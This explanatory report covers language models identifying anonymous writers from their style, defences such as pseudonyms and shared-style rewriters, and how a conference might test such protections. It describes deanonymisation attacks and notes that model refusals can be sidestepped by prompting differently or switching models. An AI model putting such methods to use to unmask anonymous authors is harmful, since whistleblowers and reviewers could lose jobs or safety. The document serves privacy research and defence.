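A simpler defence is to publish every text under a fresh pseudonym. Reddit users already create "throwaway" accounts for sensitive posts. An attacker who finds 16 posts under 16 names would have to work out that they share an author before combining their clues. If the attacker identifies the author of one post, the other 15 aren't automatically exposed, as they would be under a shared name.

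Wolinsky and colleagues' records of online chat rooms show that the longer a pseudonym lasts, the fewer people it can hide its owner among, at least against an attacker who watches when people are connected. Over about a month, 1,207 people used a room about football. A pseudonym that lasted up to an hour there could hide its owner among at least 250 people who were online the whole time. In all the rooms they compared, a pseudonym that lasted the whole month could hide its owner among only 10 to 30 people.

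Using a new name for each text doesn't change the writing, however, so each text can still reveal its author. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of naming the author of each post, someone who published 16 posts would have an 81% chance of being named at least once. The real risk is higher for well-known writers and lower for the rest. The attacker can also try to regroup the posts by style and subject, as Pham and colleagues did with anonymous chatbot conversations. Single-use names therefore work best when the texts are also rewritten, which makes them harder to regroup.

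Using a new name for each post also prevents the author from building a reputation. Readers can reasonably trust a blogger whose last five reports about a city's contracts proved accurate, but a sixth report under a new name looks like the work of a stranger. The author could prove that the same person wrote all six, but a public proof would link the posts again. New names also make it harder to answer questions. If someone asks the nurse which night the complaint refers to, a reply under a new name could come from anyone, including a manager who wants to discredit the complaint.

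A compromise is to keep one name for each conversation or subject and then retire it. Peer review works roughly like this, since a label such as "Reviewer 2" lets authors and editors follow one person's comments on a paper without linking them to that person's other reviews. In Ma and colleagues' Reddit test, cutting the bundles from 16 posts to four reduced LUAR's success against AAST from 61–64% to 9–12%. But its success with four unaltered posts was still 98%, so short-lived names alone would have protected hardly anyone. The attacker also had only four posts by each candidate for comparison, and an employer with years of emails would have many more.

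Someone who needs a lasting pseudonym can gain some protection by accepting delays. Wolinsky and colleagues calculated that a month-long pseudonym could keep an anonymity set of about 200 people in some chat rooms if its owner posted at most once a day and the system treated everyone who connected that day as a possible author. They also designed a system, Buddies, that blocks any post that would shrink the set below a size the user has chosen. This made conversation difficult. Half of the pseudonyms in the chat records would normally have lasted at least a day, but when the researchers required groups of 32 or more, half became unusable within about an hour. Buddies also hides only when people connect, because the researchers assume that users don't give themselves away in what they write.

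## What does writing alike cost?

Someone who hides in a crowd by writing like everyone else gives up some of their own style. That may hardly matter on a chess forum, but in a complaint or a personal story, readers can tell from the wording how the writer knows something and how strongly they feel about it.

### How private rewriting changes grammar

*Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (Arnold, 2026) measured what two differentially private tools remove from text. DP-MLM replaces words one at a time, while DP-Paraphrase uses a small language model to paraphrase the text. Arnold counted 67 grammatical features in 9,691 English web documents, from personal blogs to legal terms, before and after running each tool at five privacy budgets between 10 and 250.

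DP-Paraphrase and DP-MLM both used fewer personal pronouns, direct questions and references to time and place than the original texts. DP-Paraphrase also used "because" and "although" less often, and words such as "since", "while" and "whereas" up to two and a half times as often. DP-MLM stayed closer to the originals, keeping nearly all of the ten features that changed most within about half to one and a half times their original frequency.

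To see how these changes affected the tone, Arnold used a set of scales that the linguist Douglas Biber had built from features that tend to occur together. One scale runs from informational writing, such as a technical report, to involved writing, such as a chatty blog post. A text's score on a scale is

D = Σz⁺ − Σz⁻

Here z is how many standard deviations a feature's frequency is above or below average. The first sum covers features typical of one end of the scale, such as pronouns in involved writing, and the second covers features typical of the other end, such as long words in informational writing. A text with pronouns 2 standard deviations above average and word length 1 below would get 2 − (−1) = 3 from those two features.

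Both tools moved documents towards the informational end, DP-MLM about half as far as DP-Paraphrase. DP-Paraphrase also made stories read more like descriptions and persuasive writing more neutral. Here is an invented complaint that illustrates the changes:

> I was alone on the children's ward last Tuesday night. Who thought that was safe? We had two extra babies on oxygen because the ward upstairs was full, and I couldn't be with both. You must bring back the second night nurse.

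And here is an invented rewrite that makes many of the same changes as DP-Paraphrase:

> A nurse worked alone on a children's ward during a night shift. Two extra babies received oxygen while another ward was full. One nurse could not attend to both. The hospital could restore the second night nurse.

The second version keeps most of the facts, but a manager can no longer tell whether the writer was the nurse or had heard the story from someone else. The full ward now appears as a coincidence instead of the reason for the extra babies, and the demand has become a suggestion.

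Only some of these losses help to hide the nurse. Leaving out the date does, but changing "because" to "while" probably protects nobody. Arnold's results suggest that tools make many changes like the second. As the privacy budget grew, DP-MLM's output came closer to the original style, but DP-Paraphrase's levelled off well short of it. Arnold attributes this to the narrow range of styles in the paraphrases used to train the model. If so, part of the lost style was a side effect of the model and did not add privacy.

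Arnold didn't test whether an attacker could still name the authors, so the experiment doesn't show how much style a tool has to remove. It also doesn't show what would be lost under a strong mathematical guarantee, because it used the same large per-token budgets as the DP-MLM paper.

### Do people write more alike when a model helps?

Most style normalisation would use an ordinary language model, and millions of people already write with one. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises two early experiments. Padmakumar and He found that essays by different people became less diverse when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more like one another. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that online writing varied less in complexity after ChatGPT's launch,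 although other things changed over that period too.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 of them to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of this group had the model write much of the essay. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group, which had no model, rated theirs, but they were just as satisfied. Their essays contained half as many pronouns, and the share that took no side was 69% higher. People who could use the model but did so lightly or not at all wrote essays much like those of the control group.

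Because participants chose how much to use the model, the heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with, for example by having weaker opinions about money. A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each, and had three models revise them. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%. The students' own revisions, in response to the same comments, typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model told to correct only the grammar deleted "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

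Access to a model doesn't always make people write alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write about it, and randomly chose which of them could use AI. Allowing AI raised the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated by 22 percentage points, but the essays were no more similar to one another than the control group's. More than half of the students with access asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, and only 29% asked it to draft responses.

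These results are consistent if the similarity depends on how much of the text the model writes. A rewriter writes all of it, so its users are likely to lose at least as much of their voice as the heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study.

A language model can remove much of an author's recognisable style even when asked to keep their voice. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) had a small model rewrite blog posts for clarity and professionalism, not anonymity. LUAR, the neural network for recognising authors, matched 82% of the originals to the right blogger out of 50, but only 15% of the rewrites. When told to preserve the author's voice, the model still removed most of what LUAR had recognised. The study measured recognition by software, though, and a blogger's friends may notice different things.

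### Whose habits disappear?

A common style is closer to some people's writing than to others'. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. Some participants in each country, chosen at random, got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

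With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, or 0.44 standard deviations. A classifier's accuracy at telling which country a writer came from fell from 91% to 84% overall, and from 83% to 60% on the emails, which contained few references to Indian or American culture. Grammar correction doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

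Suggestions moved the Indian participants' essays towards the Americans' more than the reverse. When only the Indian participants had suggestions, their essays became more like the Americans' unaided ones by 0.22 standard deviations. When only the Americans had them, their essays became more like the Indians' unaided ones by 0.12. The content changed as well as the style. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one with suggestions described a time of "happiness and warmth".

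In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) studied researchers, whose English is usually fluent. They trained classifiers to infer an author's first language, or variety of English, from a paper's abstract. The table shows how often one classifier recognised each group in abstracts from 2015 or earlier, before and after GPT-4o rewrote them. The rewrites ranged from light proofreading to full revision, and the figures are averages.

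| Authors | Recognised in original | Recognised after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| American English | 70% | 77% |
| British English | 56% | 11% |
| French | 64% | 26% |
| German | 70% | 49% |
| Italian | 82% | 46% |
| Chinese | 92% | 53% |
| Japanese | 72% | 42% |
| Korean | 76% | 77% |

The American and Korean figures held up partly because the classifier gave those two labels to more of other people's abstracts. Only a third of the rewritten abstracts it labelled American had American authors, compared with 60% before rewriting. The labels it was checked against are also estimates, which Utami and Sasano based on authors' names and affiliations.

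Researchers had begun to write more alike before language models became common. On abstracts left as published, the same classifier was right 73% of the time for papers up to 2015, 65% for 2016–2022 and 63% for 2023–2025. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and it coincided with the arrival of much better machine translation.

Rewriting text with a language model can remove the ways regional varieties of English express politeness. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, asked five small open models to make text in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English more professional. The models removed 72% of expressions that convey politeness or respect, such as "Respected sir", and 37% of distinctive vocabulary. For example, "Kindly do the needful" became "Please complete the task". Asking the models to preserve regional expressions reduced the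 average loss by 29%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because Navneet and colleagues report two very different overall rates of loss (10% and 53%) and didn't ask speakers of these varieties to judge the results.

Models can also get a variety of English wrong when someone asks for it. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes how ChatGPT exaggerated Nigerian English by borrowing heavily from Nigerian Pidgin. The article also cites a user's report that ChatGPT often slipped into American English when asked for British. So a tool that offered each community its own common style might caricature some of those styles.

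### When the disguise looks like a machine

A rewritten text may hide its author but still show that a model wrote it. Desai and colleagues tested whether frontier models could tell who had written a text's prose and, separately, who had come up with its ideas. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or edited the prose, the six leading closed models correctly attributed the prose to AI 77–81% of the time. In some of these texts, the model had changed as little as 2% of the words, so a fully rewritten text is probably easier to recognise.

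Malik and Awan suggest that heavily rewritten messages may escape detection, but they cite research on older detectors. Desai and colleagues' results are a better guide to what a reader with a current model could find out.

Some institutions reject text of this kind. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, prohibits reviewers from using AI to generate reviews, but Pangram still classed 21% of about 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated. The conference has good reason for this rule. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of the same papers and found that the AI-generated ones gave scores one point higher on average and gave less weight to whether the research was clear or important. A reviewer who only had a model reword their own criticisms wouldn't cause that problem, but their review could look just like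 one that a model generated.

In literature, an accusation can do harm before anyone has settled whether it is true. In May 2026, people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, but the organisers cleared the author. Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born Canadian novelist, fared worse. De Vignemont (2026) reports in *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* that an anonymous account with 92 followers posted Pangram results suggesting that AI had written almost all of Orélien's novel about a teacher who flees Haiti. Other detectors gave conflicting results, and Orélien insists on having written the book alone. Within days, the jury of the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize, removed the novel from its shortlist.

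The jury also ran the other 15 shortlisted books through Pangram. Its president said they had passed, apart from a few traces in books the jury didn't name. In an opinion piece, de Vignemont argues that the accusers had political reasons for choosing a Black immigrant's novel about migration. Whatever their motives, the case shows that accusations depend on whose work people check, as well as on what a detector finds.

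Current detectors rarely flag human-written text, at least in English. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 human-written documents in Desai and colleagues' tests. But if someone has used a rewriter, an accuser would be right that AI produced the wording, and could easily persuade others that the story was invented too. Orélien could at least answer in public, but a nurse who has to stay anonymous can't show anyone her drafts or give an interview.

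Readers may also trust a text less just because they suspect that AI wrote it. Malik and Awan cite a 2019 experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people profiles of hosts renting out rooms. Readers who believed that AI had written some of the profiles placed less trust in the hosts whose profiles they suspected. But readers who believed that AI had written all of them trusted the hosts about as much as usual. The result may not apply to texts such as complaints about patient safety, and attitudes to AI have probably changed since 2019. If the pattern still holds, a rewriter would damage its users' credibility most when only a few people use it.

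Editors could reduce the harm by checking who supplied the ideas instead of who wrote the prose. When a person had supplied the ideas and AI the prose, the same six models correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 96–99% of texts. A conference that cares about who did the thinking could therefore accept rewritten reviews and reject those with AI-generated opinions. It would still accept some of the latter, because the models missed 6–11% of the cases in which AI had supplied both ideas and prose.

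### When a neutral voice is welcome

Many people don't want their writing to reveal where they come from. Second-language writers may be glad to lose the traces that Utami and Sasano's classifiers detected. Utami and Sasano cite research showing that these writers use language models more than native speakers do. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indian participants accepted a larger share of the suggestions than Americans did, and finished their tasks 35% faster than Indian participants who had no suggestions.

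A distinctive style can also expose people to prejudice, including from machines. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* cites a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which nearly all the models tested reasoned worse on prompts in African American English than on equivalent prompts in standard American English. A rewriter could protect people from such treatment even if they didn't need to hide their names. But it wouldn't correct the prejudice, and people who kept their own style might stand out more.

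For a whistleblower who could lose their job, a bland complaint is usually better than none. They may also have little use for a personal voice if the complaint gives enough facts to check. But unlike a novel, a complaint has to keep the signs that its writer saw what happened, and Arnold's tools tended to remove them. "I saw one nurse on the ward" is no more distinctive in style than "one nurse staffed the ward", so a rewriter could keep the first person and the causes while changing the rest.

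### Who pays when everyone has to take part?

If rewriting is optional, only the people who choose it bear its drawbacks. However, their anonymity set may be small, and their prose may look suspicious beside everyone else's. Making rewriting compulsory would solve both problems, but it would impose the drawbacks on people who never needed to hide.

What writers lose by writing alike depends on the target style. Suppose that 90 members of a group write in one style and 10 in another, and let the distance between the two styles be 1.

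| Target style | Change for each of the 90 | Change for each of the ten | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| The group's average | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Halfway between | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |

Adopting the majority's style requires the least change overall, but the minority has to make all of it. Even if everyone adopts the group's average style, each minority member has to change nine times as much as each majority member. Sharing the change equally would require five times as much total change as adopting the majority's style, and everyone would have to write in a style that isn't natural to them.

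Current language models don't match any row exactly. They seem to pull Indian and British writers towards American English, but they also change how Americans write. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, whose participants were all American residents and native speakers, essays that relied heavily on the model clustered separately from those people wrote themselves. With such a model, everyone would lose some of their own style, and some people would lose much more.

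The writers who have to change their style most may also gain the most protection, because the habits that set them apart are often the ones that identify them. Compulsory rewriting is therefore easier to defend when all members face a similar danger than when some members don't want protection and have to change mainly so that others can hide among them.

How much people lose by writing alike also depends on why they write. Reviewers write to help an editor decide about a paper, and they can still use their own voice in everything they sign. A conference could announce that it rewrites every review, so nobody would have to wonder which ones a machine had worded. A support forum for survivors of abuse is a harder case. Its members may need anonymity more than reviewers do, but many write to tell their story in their own words.

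## How would an anonymity set for writing be built and tested?

Peer review is a good place to start, because a conference already controls who writes the reviews, what form they take and when anyone can read them. The example here is an invented conference with 3,000 reviewers and 3,000 papers. Each reviewer writes four reviews, and each paper receives four.

### A conference that rewrites every review

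One language model rewrites all 12,000 reviews with the same instructions and settings, and no reviewer can opt out. The reviewers therefore share defaults, as Tor Browser's users do, and a rewritten review gives no hint that its author had a special reason to hide.

If the conference sent the original reviews to an AI company, the company would receive the texts from which its models can identify reviewers. Desai and colleagues reduced this risk in their study by sending only the text of each review and withholding the names, email addresses and the key linking reviews to reviewers. But the text alone is often enough to identify the reviewer, so it would be safer for the conference to run a downloadable model on its own computers.

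The conference's database is another weak point. Wang and Luo describe how a flaw in OpenReview, which hosted reviewing for ICLR 2026, exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 submissions, about 45% of the total. People then reportedly tried to bribe, harass and intimidate reviewers. Rewriting would not have protected anyone from this leak, so the invented conference deletes each original once the reviewer has approved the new version. It needs a record of who reviewed what in case of misconduct, but it encrypts the record so that two chairs must open it together, and destroys it after a year.

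The rewriter may change vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and layout, and it sorts the comments by page. It may not alter the scores, add or drop a criticism, or make one stronger or weaker. The strength of a criticism is hard to preserve in a common style, because one reviewer may write "somewhat unclear" where another would write "incomprehensible" about the same problem. Reviewers therefore mark each comment as fatal, serious or minor, and the rewriter uses one standard phrase for each rating.

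Reviewers often recommend their own papers, so references need separate treatment. The conference merges the suggestions from a paper's four reviewers into one alphabetical list. The authors may notice that the list includes three papers by the same person, but they can't tell which review that person wrote, if any. Merging doesn't work for a criticism that makes sense only with its reference attached.

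Reviewers must be able to reject a rewrite that misstates their views, but anything they type into it could bring back their writing habits. They can therefore only mark a sentence as wrong and explain the error, and the model then tries again. The software offers one version of each comment. Reviewers would find it more pleasant to choose between versions, but a choice among four can reveal up to 2 bits (log₂ 4) about the reviewer, and ten choices up to 20 bits. The software also selects the wording of a reviewer's four reviews together so that they don't share a subtle writing habit.

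The conference releases all the reviews at once, in random order and with a new label on each, so that nobody can connect a late review with a reviewer who was travelling. Replies during the discussion period also go through the rewriter, and the conference releases them once a day. It shows reviews only to the chairs and each paper's authors until it has decided which papers to accept. Until then, outsiders can't run an attack like Wang and Luo's, which matches public reviews to the reviewers' own submissions. Hiding only the authors' replies to reviewers would achieve much less, because the attack still ranked the right paper first for 30.5% of reviews without those replies, compared with 34.6% with them.

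### From 3,000 reviewers to 20

Suppose the rewriter removes every trace of anyone's style. One review of a paper on speech recognition for rare languages objects that the recordings come from an archive with a little-known labelling error.

| What the attacker takes into account | Reviewers left |
|---|---|
| Reviews for this conference | 3,000 |
| Works on speech or language | 600 |
| Has published on speech recognition | 150 |
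| Hasn't recently worked with the paper's authors | 130 |
| Knows about rare languages | 45 |
| Could know about the labelling error | 20 |

Recruiting another 3,000 reviewers who work on computer vision would add nobody to the last row. The 20 are also unlikely to be equally plausible authors. If one of them has published on the archive, and is therefore five times as likely to be the author as each of the others, that person's probability is 5/24, or 21%. The effective set size against an attacker who makes one guess is then 4.8.

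The conference can roughly estimate these numbers before release, because conferences usually match reviewers to papers by expertise. If only six reviewers could have known about the labelling error, the software could suggest a vaguer comment, such as "the recordings may contain labelling errors", although the authors would find that harder to check. Some groups are small even before anyone looks at the details. For example, one review in Wang and Luo's test had only 17 candidate papers from the same research area.

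### A tool on the whistleblower's own computer

A whistleblower may have no trustworthy organisation to do the rewriting. In Wang's version of the Machine Zone case, the critic disguises the post with offline translation software, so no company sees the original.

Dilworth built a longer chain of tools for use at home. It translates a text through Spanish and German, paraphrases it, and has a small language model rewrite it in the voice of a random persona. Dilworth avoided online services because they might leak the text or train on it, which limited the choice to models that an ordinary computer could run. The paraphraser sometimes replaced sentences with a repeated string of digits, so a user would have to check every line. Random personas also make an anonymity set harder to form, because they give users different styles instead of a common one.

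Downloadable models can be good enough for the related task of hiding who is speaking in an interview transcript. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested AURA, a system that finds details that could identify a speaker and rewrites only those passages. They used 53 interview transcripts whose speakers an AI agent had already identified. After AURA's rewrites, agents with web search identified at most seven speakers, compared with 26 to 40 after standard software had removed names and similar details. With downloadable models, AURA protected speakers about as well as it did with GPT-4.1 and kept slightly more of the useful content.

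However, AURA first has a model with web search read the original to decide what to hide. A whistleblower who ran everything else at home would have to skip this step or risk revealing the draft's contents in the searches.

Suppose 12 of a company's 400 employees know enough to have written a particular complaint. If the employer recognises the tool's style, and the company's network records show that three of the 12 downloaded the tool, the anonymity set shrinks from 12 to three. Downloading the tool at home would help, but building it into a popular word processor would be better, because having it would then reveal nothing. Updates could also divide the anonymity set, because a complaint in last year's common style would point to someone who hadn't updated.

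The employer can also download the tool and become an adaptive attacker. The tool's makers can't prevent this by keeping its instructions secret, since every user has a copy. The conference has a similar problem, because any of its 3,000 reviewers could be an attacker, and each has seen four reviews before and after rewriting.

### A forum where rewriting is optional

Suppose that an open forum has 10,000 members and that 500 of them, or 5%, use its rewriter. If 40 members could have written a particular post, only about two of them are likely to use the rewriter. A reader who recognises the rewriter's style can rule out the others. If every member used it, the anonymity set would be all 40.

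If members rewrite only their sensitive posts, the change of style shows an investigator which posts to examine. The forum could reduce this risk by rewriting every post on certain boards, or by attracting people with harmless reasons to use the tool, such as improving their English. Members would also have to trust the forum's operator, who would see their original posts along with their accounts and internet addresses unless the rewriter ran on members' own devices.

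### Can writers find out how identifiable they are?

Writers can check their risk before drafting anything by asking a model how familiar it is with their name. In Desai and colleagues' tests, when one Reddit account that Opus 5.5 could identify was paired with one that it couldn't, the model's familiarity rating ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 78% for posting activity. Familiarity ratings from one company's model can also predict how well another company's model identifies writers. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 35% of public reviews by people Gemini 4 Argon rated as familiar, and for 4.5% of the rest.

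Even this question can be risky for someone with a pseudonym, because asking about a secret username from an account in their own name gives the AI company a strong hint that the username is theirs. A conference could avoid singling anyone out by asking about all 3,000 reviewers, then warning those with high ratings.

Zhang and Zhang designed their agent to show which parts of a draft give its author away, which a familiarity rating can't do. The agent compares the draft with candidates' earlier writing and picks out the features that did most to identify the author, such as specialist terms or unusual sentence structures. It then suggests changes or turns its suggestions into instructions for a rewriter. But it relies on an OpenAI model, so anyone who uses it has to send their draft to OpenAI.

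Someone with access to the company's records could then identify the writer. If the writer later publishes a rewritten version, its content could be matched to the draft and the account that sent it. Wang notes that in the Machine Zone case, a trial court ordered Glassdoor to help identify the critic before the appeal court reversed the decision, so a writer can't assume that an AI company would win a similar case. Some services promise to keep no data, and Desai and colleagues used only such services for DeepSeek's model, but the writer still has to trust the promise.

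Writers can avoid this risk by checking the draft with a model on their own computer. But if that model doesn't recognise the author, this is only weak evidence that other models won't, because DeepSeek's downloadable model recognised far fewer authors than Fable 5.2 did.

The invented conference is in a better position because it can send frontier models only the rewritten versions, mixed together and without names, and measure how many reviewers they identify. It shouldn't keep rewriting a review until one particular model fails, though, because the disguise might then fail against an attacker trained on it, as Mutant-X's did.

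### A test that would justify the name

Before testing, the conference has to state what it promises. Suppose it promises that no attacker will correctly identify who wrote more than one review in ten, even among those by its best-known reviewers. That corresponds to an effective set size of at least 10.

The conference then recruits reviewers whose writing nobody used in developing the rewriter. It rewrites their reviews and gives them to four attackers:

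1. A frontier model that sees only the review.
2. The same model with a list of all 3,000 reviewers.
3. An agent that has the list and can also search the web and read the candidates' papers.
4. A classifier trained on the candidates' other writing after it has been through the rewriter.

Each attacker first gets one review, then all four reviews by the same person. The language models run at their highest reasoning setting. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 at that setting named 8% of the Reddit accounts it rated unfamiliar, and none at lower settings.

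The attackers also try to name who wrote each original review. If they fail on the originals, their failure on the rewrites doesn't show that rewriting hid the authors. Finally, they try to name who wrote each review from a bare list of its points, which shows how much of their success comes from the content.

Replacing one part of an attack can make it far more effective. When Wang and Luo used the language model GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-6 Luna for their system's final ranking, correct first guesses rose from 34.6% to 56.4%. The cost of the whole run rose from about $3 to $143, which a determined attacker could easily pay. They tested the rewritten reviews only with Luna, so those results probably understate the danger.

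Opus 5.5 declined to make 9% of the comparisons. A test shouldn't count these refusals as evidence of anonymity, because an attacker can use another model.

An average below one in ten wouldn't keep the promise. If attackers correctly attributed 8% of the 12,000 reviews, those reviews could all come from 240 people whom they recognised every time. The conference therefore needs separate results for the best-known reviewers. In Desai and colleagues' privately contributed collection, which excluded nobody for being well known, Opus 5.5 named the two most senior reviewers for 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four people for 23% of theirs.

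Each group has to include enough people. If attackers get one review from each of 30 reviewers and fail to name any of them, the conference can be 95% confident that the true identification rate is below 10%. A single success would raise that limit to about 15%. Testing four reviews by each person doesn't replace testing more people, because a model that recognises someone once is likely to recognise them again.

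The test must also let attackers decline to answer. An attacker that names only 2% of the authors, but is always right when it does, reduces those authors' anonymity set to one.

### How do existing evaluations compare?

Researchers have tried most parts of this test on altered text, but in separate studies:

| Condition | Who has tested it |
|---|---|
| Adaptive attacker | Khan and colleagues, with a small classifier |
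| Recent frontier model, no list | Desai and colleagues, with Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon |
| Language model with a list of candidates | Wang and Luo, with candidate papers and GPT-6 Luna |
| Agent with web access | Li and colleagues, with older models and AURA's output |
| Several texts per author | Ma and colleagues, with specialised software |
| Separate results for exposed authors | Desai and colleagues, by familiarity |

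None of these studies tested an adaptive attacker that used a current frontier model, so nobody knows how well a common style would protect reviewers from one. An attacker could adapt a language model without retraining it by showing it examples of the candidates' writing before and after rewriting.

The best-known benchmarks for text anonymisation usually measure whether a tool hides the person a text describes, rather than the person who wrote it. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) discusses the Text Anonymization Benchmark, a collection of English-language court cases in which annotators marked everything a tool should mask. A tool could mask all of it and still leave the judge recognisable from the prose. The survey also cites researchers who argue for attacking the anonymised text instead of only comparing it with the annotators' marks.

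Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) took that approach with 12 anonymisation tools in *RAT-Bench*. They drew realistic personal details from US census data, had a language model write texts containing them, and ran each text through the tools. Another model then tried to recover the details. A person counted as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other traits that fewer than five people in the country were likely to share them. On average, the model identified 44% of people when the texts stated the details in a standard form and 69% when they used unusual forms.

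On the benchmark, a rewriter that repeatedly attacked and revised its own output worked very well when it knew exactly which traits to hide, but less well with a generic list. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) extends the benchmark to Malaysia, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker and the same threshold of five people. Neither version can test whether a tool hides an author's style, because a language model wrote all the texts.

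Krčo and colleagues report that UK guidance on the "motivated intruder" test, a check of whether a determined outsider could identify someone, now requires organisations to consider language models. The conference could apply the same principle to its reviewers.

### New attackers can read old reviews

A successful test shows protection only against the attackers who took part, so the conference should repeat it whenever a much stronger model appears, using the same volunteers' reviews. Cost is not a major obstacle, since Desai and colleagues estimate that their experiments on naming human authors, which covered 18,677 texts, cost about $2,700, excluding some runs.

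If a new model breaks the promised anonymity, the conference can warn its reviewers and improve the rewriter for next year, but it can't recall the reviews it has already released, because readers may have copied them. Later models can't recover any style that the rewriter removed, but the attackers' failure to find any in a test doesn't prove that none remained.

Reviewers may also become easier to recognise as they publish more. A doctoral student whom no model can recognise in 2026 could be a well-known professor in 2036. A model trained on the professor's work might then recognise the reviews they wrote as a student, unless their writing habits have changed a great deal.

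The conference therefore needs a safety margin. With 20 equally likely authors, an attacker's first guess is right 5% of the time. If better models and new public information doubled that rate every two years, it would reach the promised limit of 10% after two years and 20% after four. The conference could widen the margin by making the reviews vaguer, or it could keep them off the public web permanently so that far fewer people have copies.

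The harm from a late identification depends on the writer. After ten years, a rejected author may no longer care who reviewed their paper, but a whistleblower still working in the same industry could lose their job over a complaint. Someone who criticised a government may be in more danger after a change of regime than when they wrote.

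## Should models be trained not to name anonymous authors?

Writers and conferences can make an author harder to recognise, but changing the models is up to the companies that make them. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI trained their models not to name anonymous authors, even writers who don't know that models can recognise their style would benefit. How a model refuses matters, though, because some ways of refusing reveal part of the answer.

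### Four ways to protect an author

Suppose a hospital manager pastes the nurse's anonymous complaint into a chatbot and asks who wrote it. The model could decline to answer, or give only a broad description, such as "someone who works nights". If the manager had asked only for a summary, the model could provide one without mentioning that it recognised the nurse. The company that made the model could also try to remove what it had learned about the nurse, so that it couldn't recognise their writing.

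Declining to name authors protects everyone in the anonymity set only if the model gives the same reply whoever the author is. Suppose again that 100 people are equally likely to have written a text, and that the model recognises 50 of them nine times out of ten and never recognises the other 50. If it replies "I know who wrote this but won't tell you", the manager can rule out the 50 it never recognises. If it always replies "I don't name anonymous authors", the manager learns nothing about who wrote the text.

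An opt-out register would have the same flaw. If 20 of the 3,342 ICML reviewers asked a company never to name them, and its model went on naming everyone else it recognised, a refusal would suggest that the author was one of those 20. A rule against naming anyone except famous authors would do less damage, because a refusal would reveal only that the author isn't famous, which is true of nearly everyone.

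Even coarse answers can identify an author when combined, and a dozen yes-or-no answers could be enough to pick out one ICML reviewer. A model could give one vague description and refuse to add to it, but it may have no record of what it said in an earlier conversation or to another user. Answering questions like "Did Ana write this?" can also reveal the author, since an employer with 12 suspects would have to ask about 11 of them at most.

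A model that recognises an author without being asked can do harm even if it never names them. Suppose a conference chair asks for a summary of four anonymous reviews, and the model recognises one as the work of an eminent reviewer. If it gives that review more space, the other three lose the equal hearing that anonymity should have given them. A company could test for this by rewriting the reviews to disguise their style and comparing the model's summaries before and after.

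### What models do now

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were the most reluctant of the models that Desai and colleagues tested, but they refused on fewer than 2% of documents. They also sometimes explained the evidence but concluded that the author was "anonymous". Counting these answers as well as refusals, Fable 5.2 named nobody for 6.9% of documents and Opus 5.5 for 6.0%. Only 50 of Fable 5.2's 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person.

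The same model can decline to answer much more often when people access it differently. Fable 5.2 gave no answer on 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, compared with 14 through the direct connection used for the main results.

Desai and colleagues tested this on 500 Reddit comments and 500 signed journal reviews with the signatures removed. They used the main study's long prompt, which told the model to give its best answer even when unsure, and a short one that only asked who wrote the text. They also replaced Claude Code's standard instructions with their own, turned off its tools and removed the account holder's email address.

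| Texts and prompt | Route | Named someone | Named the right person | Refused | Said it couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, long | Direct | 480 | 181 | 16 | 2 |
| Reddit, long | Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 199 | 9 |
| Reddit, short | Direct | 296 | 157 | 77 | 126 |
| Reddit, short | Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 443 | 23 |
| Reviews, long | Direct | 442 | 134 | 14 | 28 |
| Reviews, long | Claude Code | 184 | 97 | 268 | 32 |
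| Reviews, short | Direct | 294 | 128 | 22 | 168 |
| Reviews, short | Claude Code | 64 | 47 | 205 | 218 |

The few remaining replies in each row of 500 were blocked requests or other failures. Both samples include an unusually large share of writers familiar to Fable 5.2, so its success rates here are higher than they would be for typical texts.

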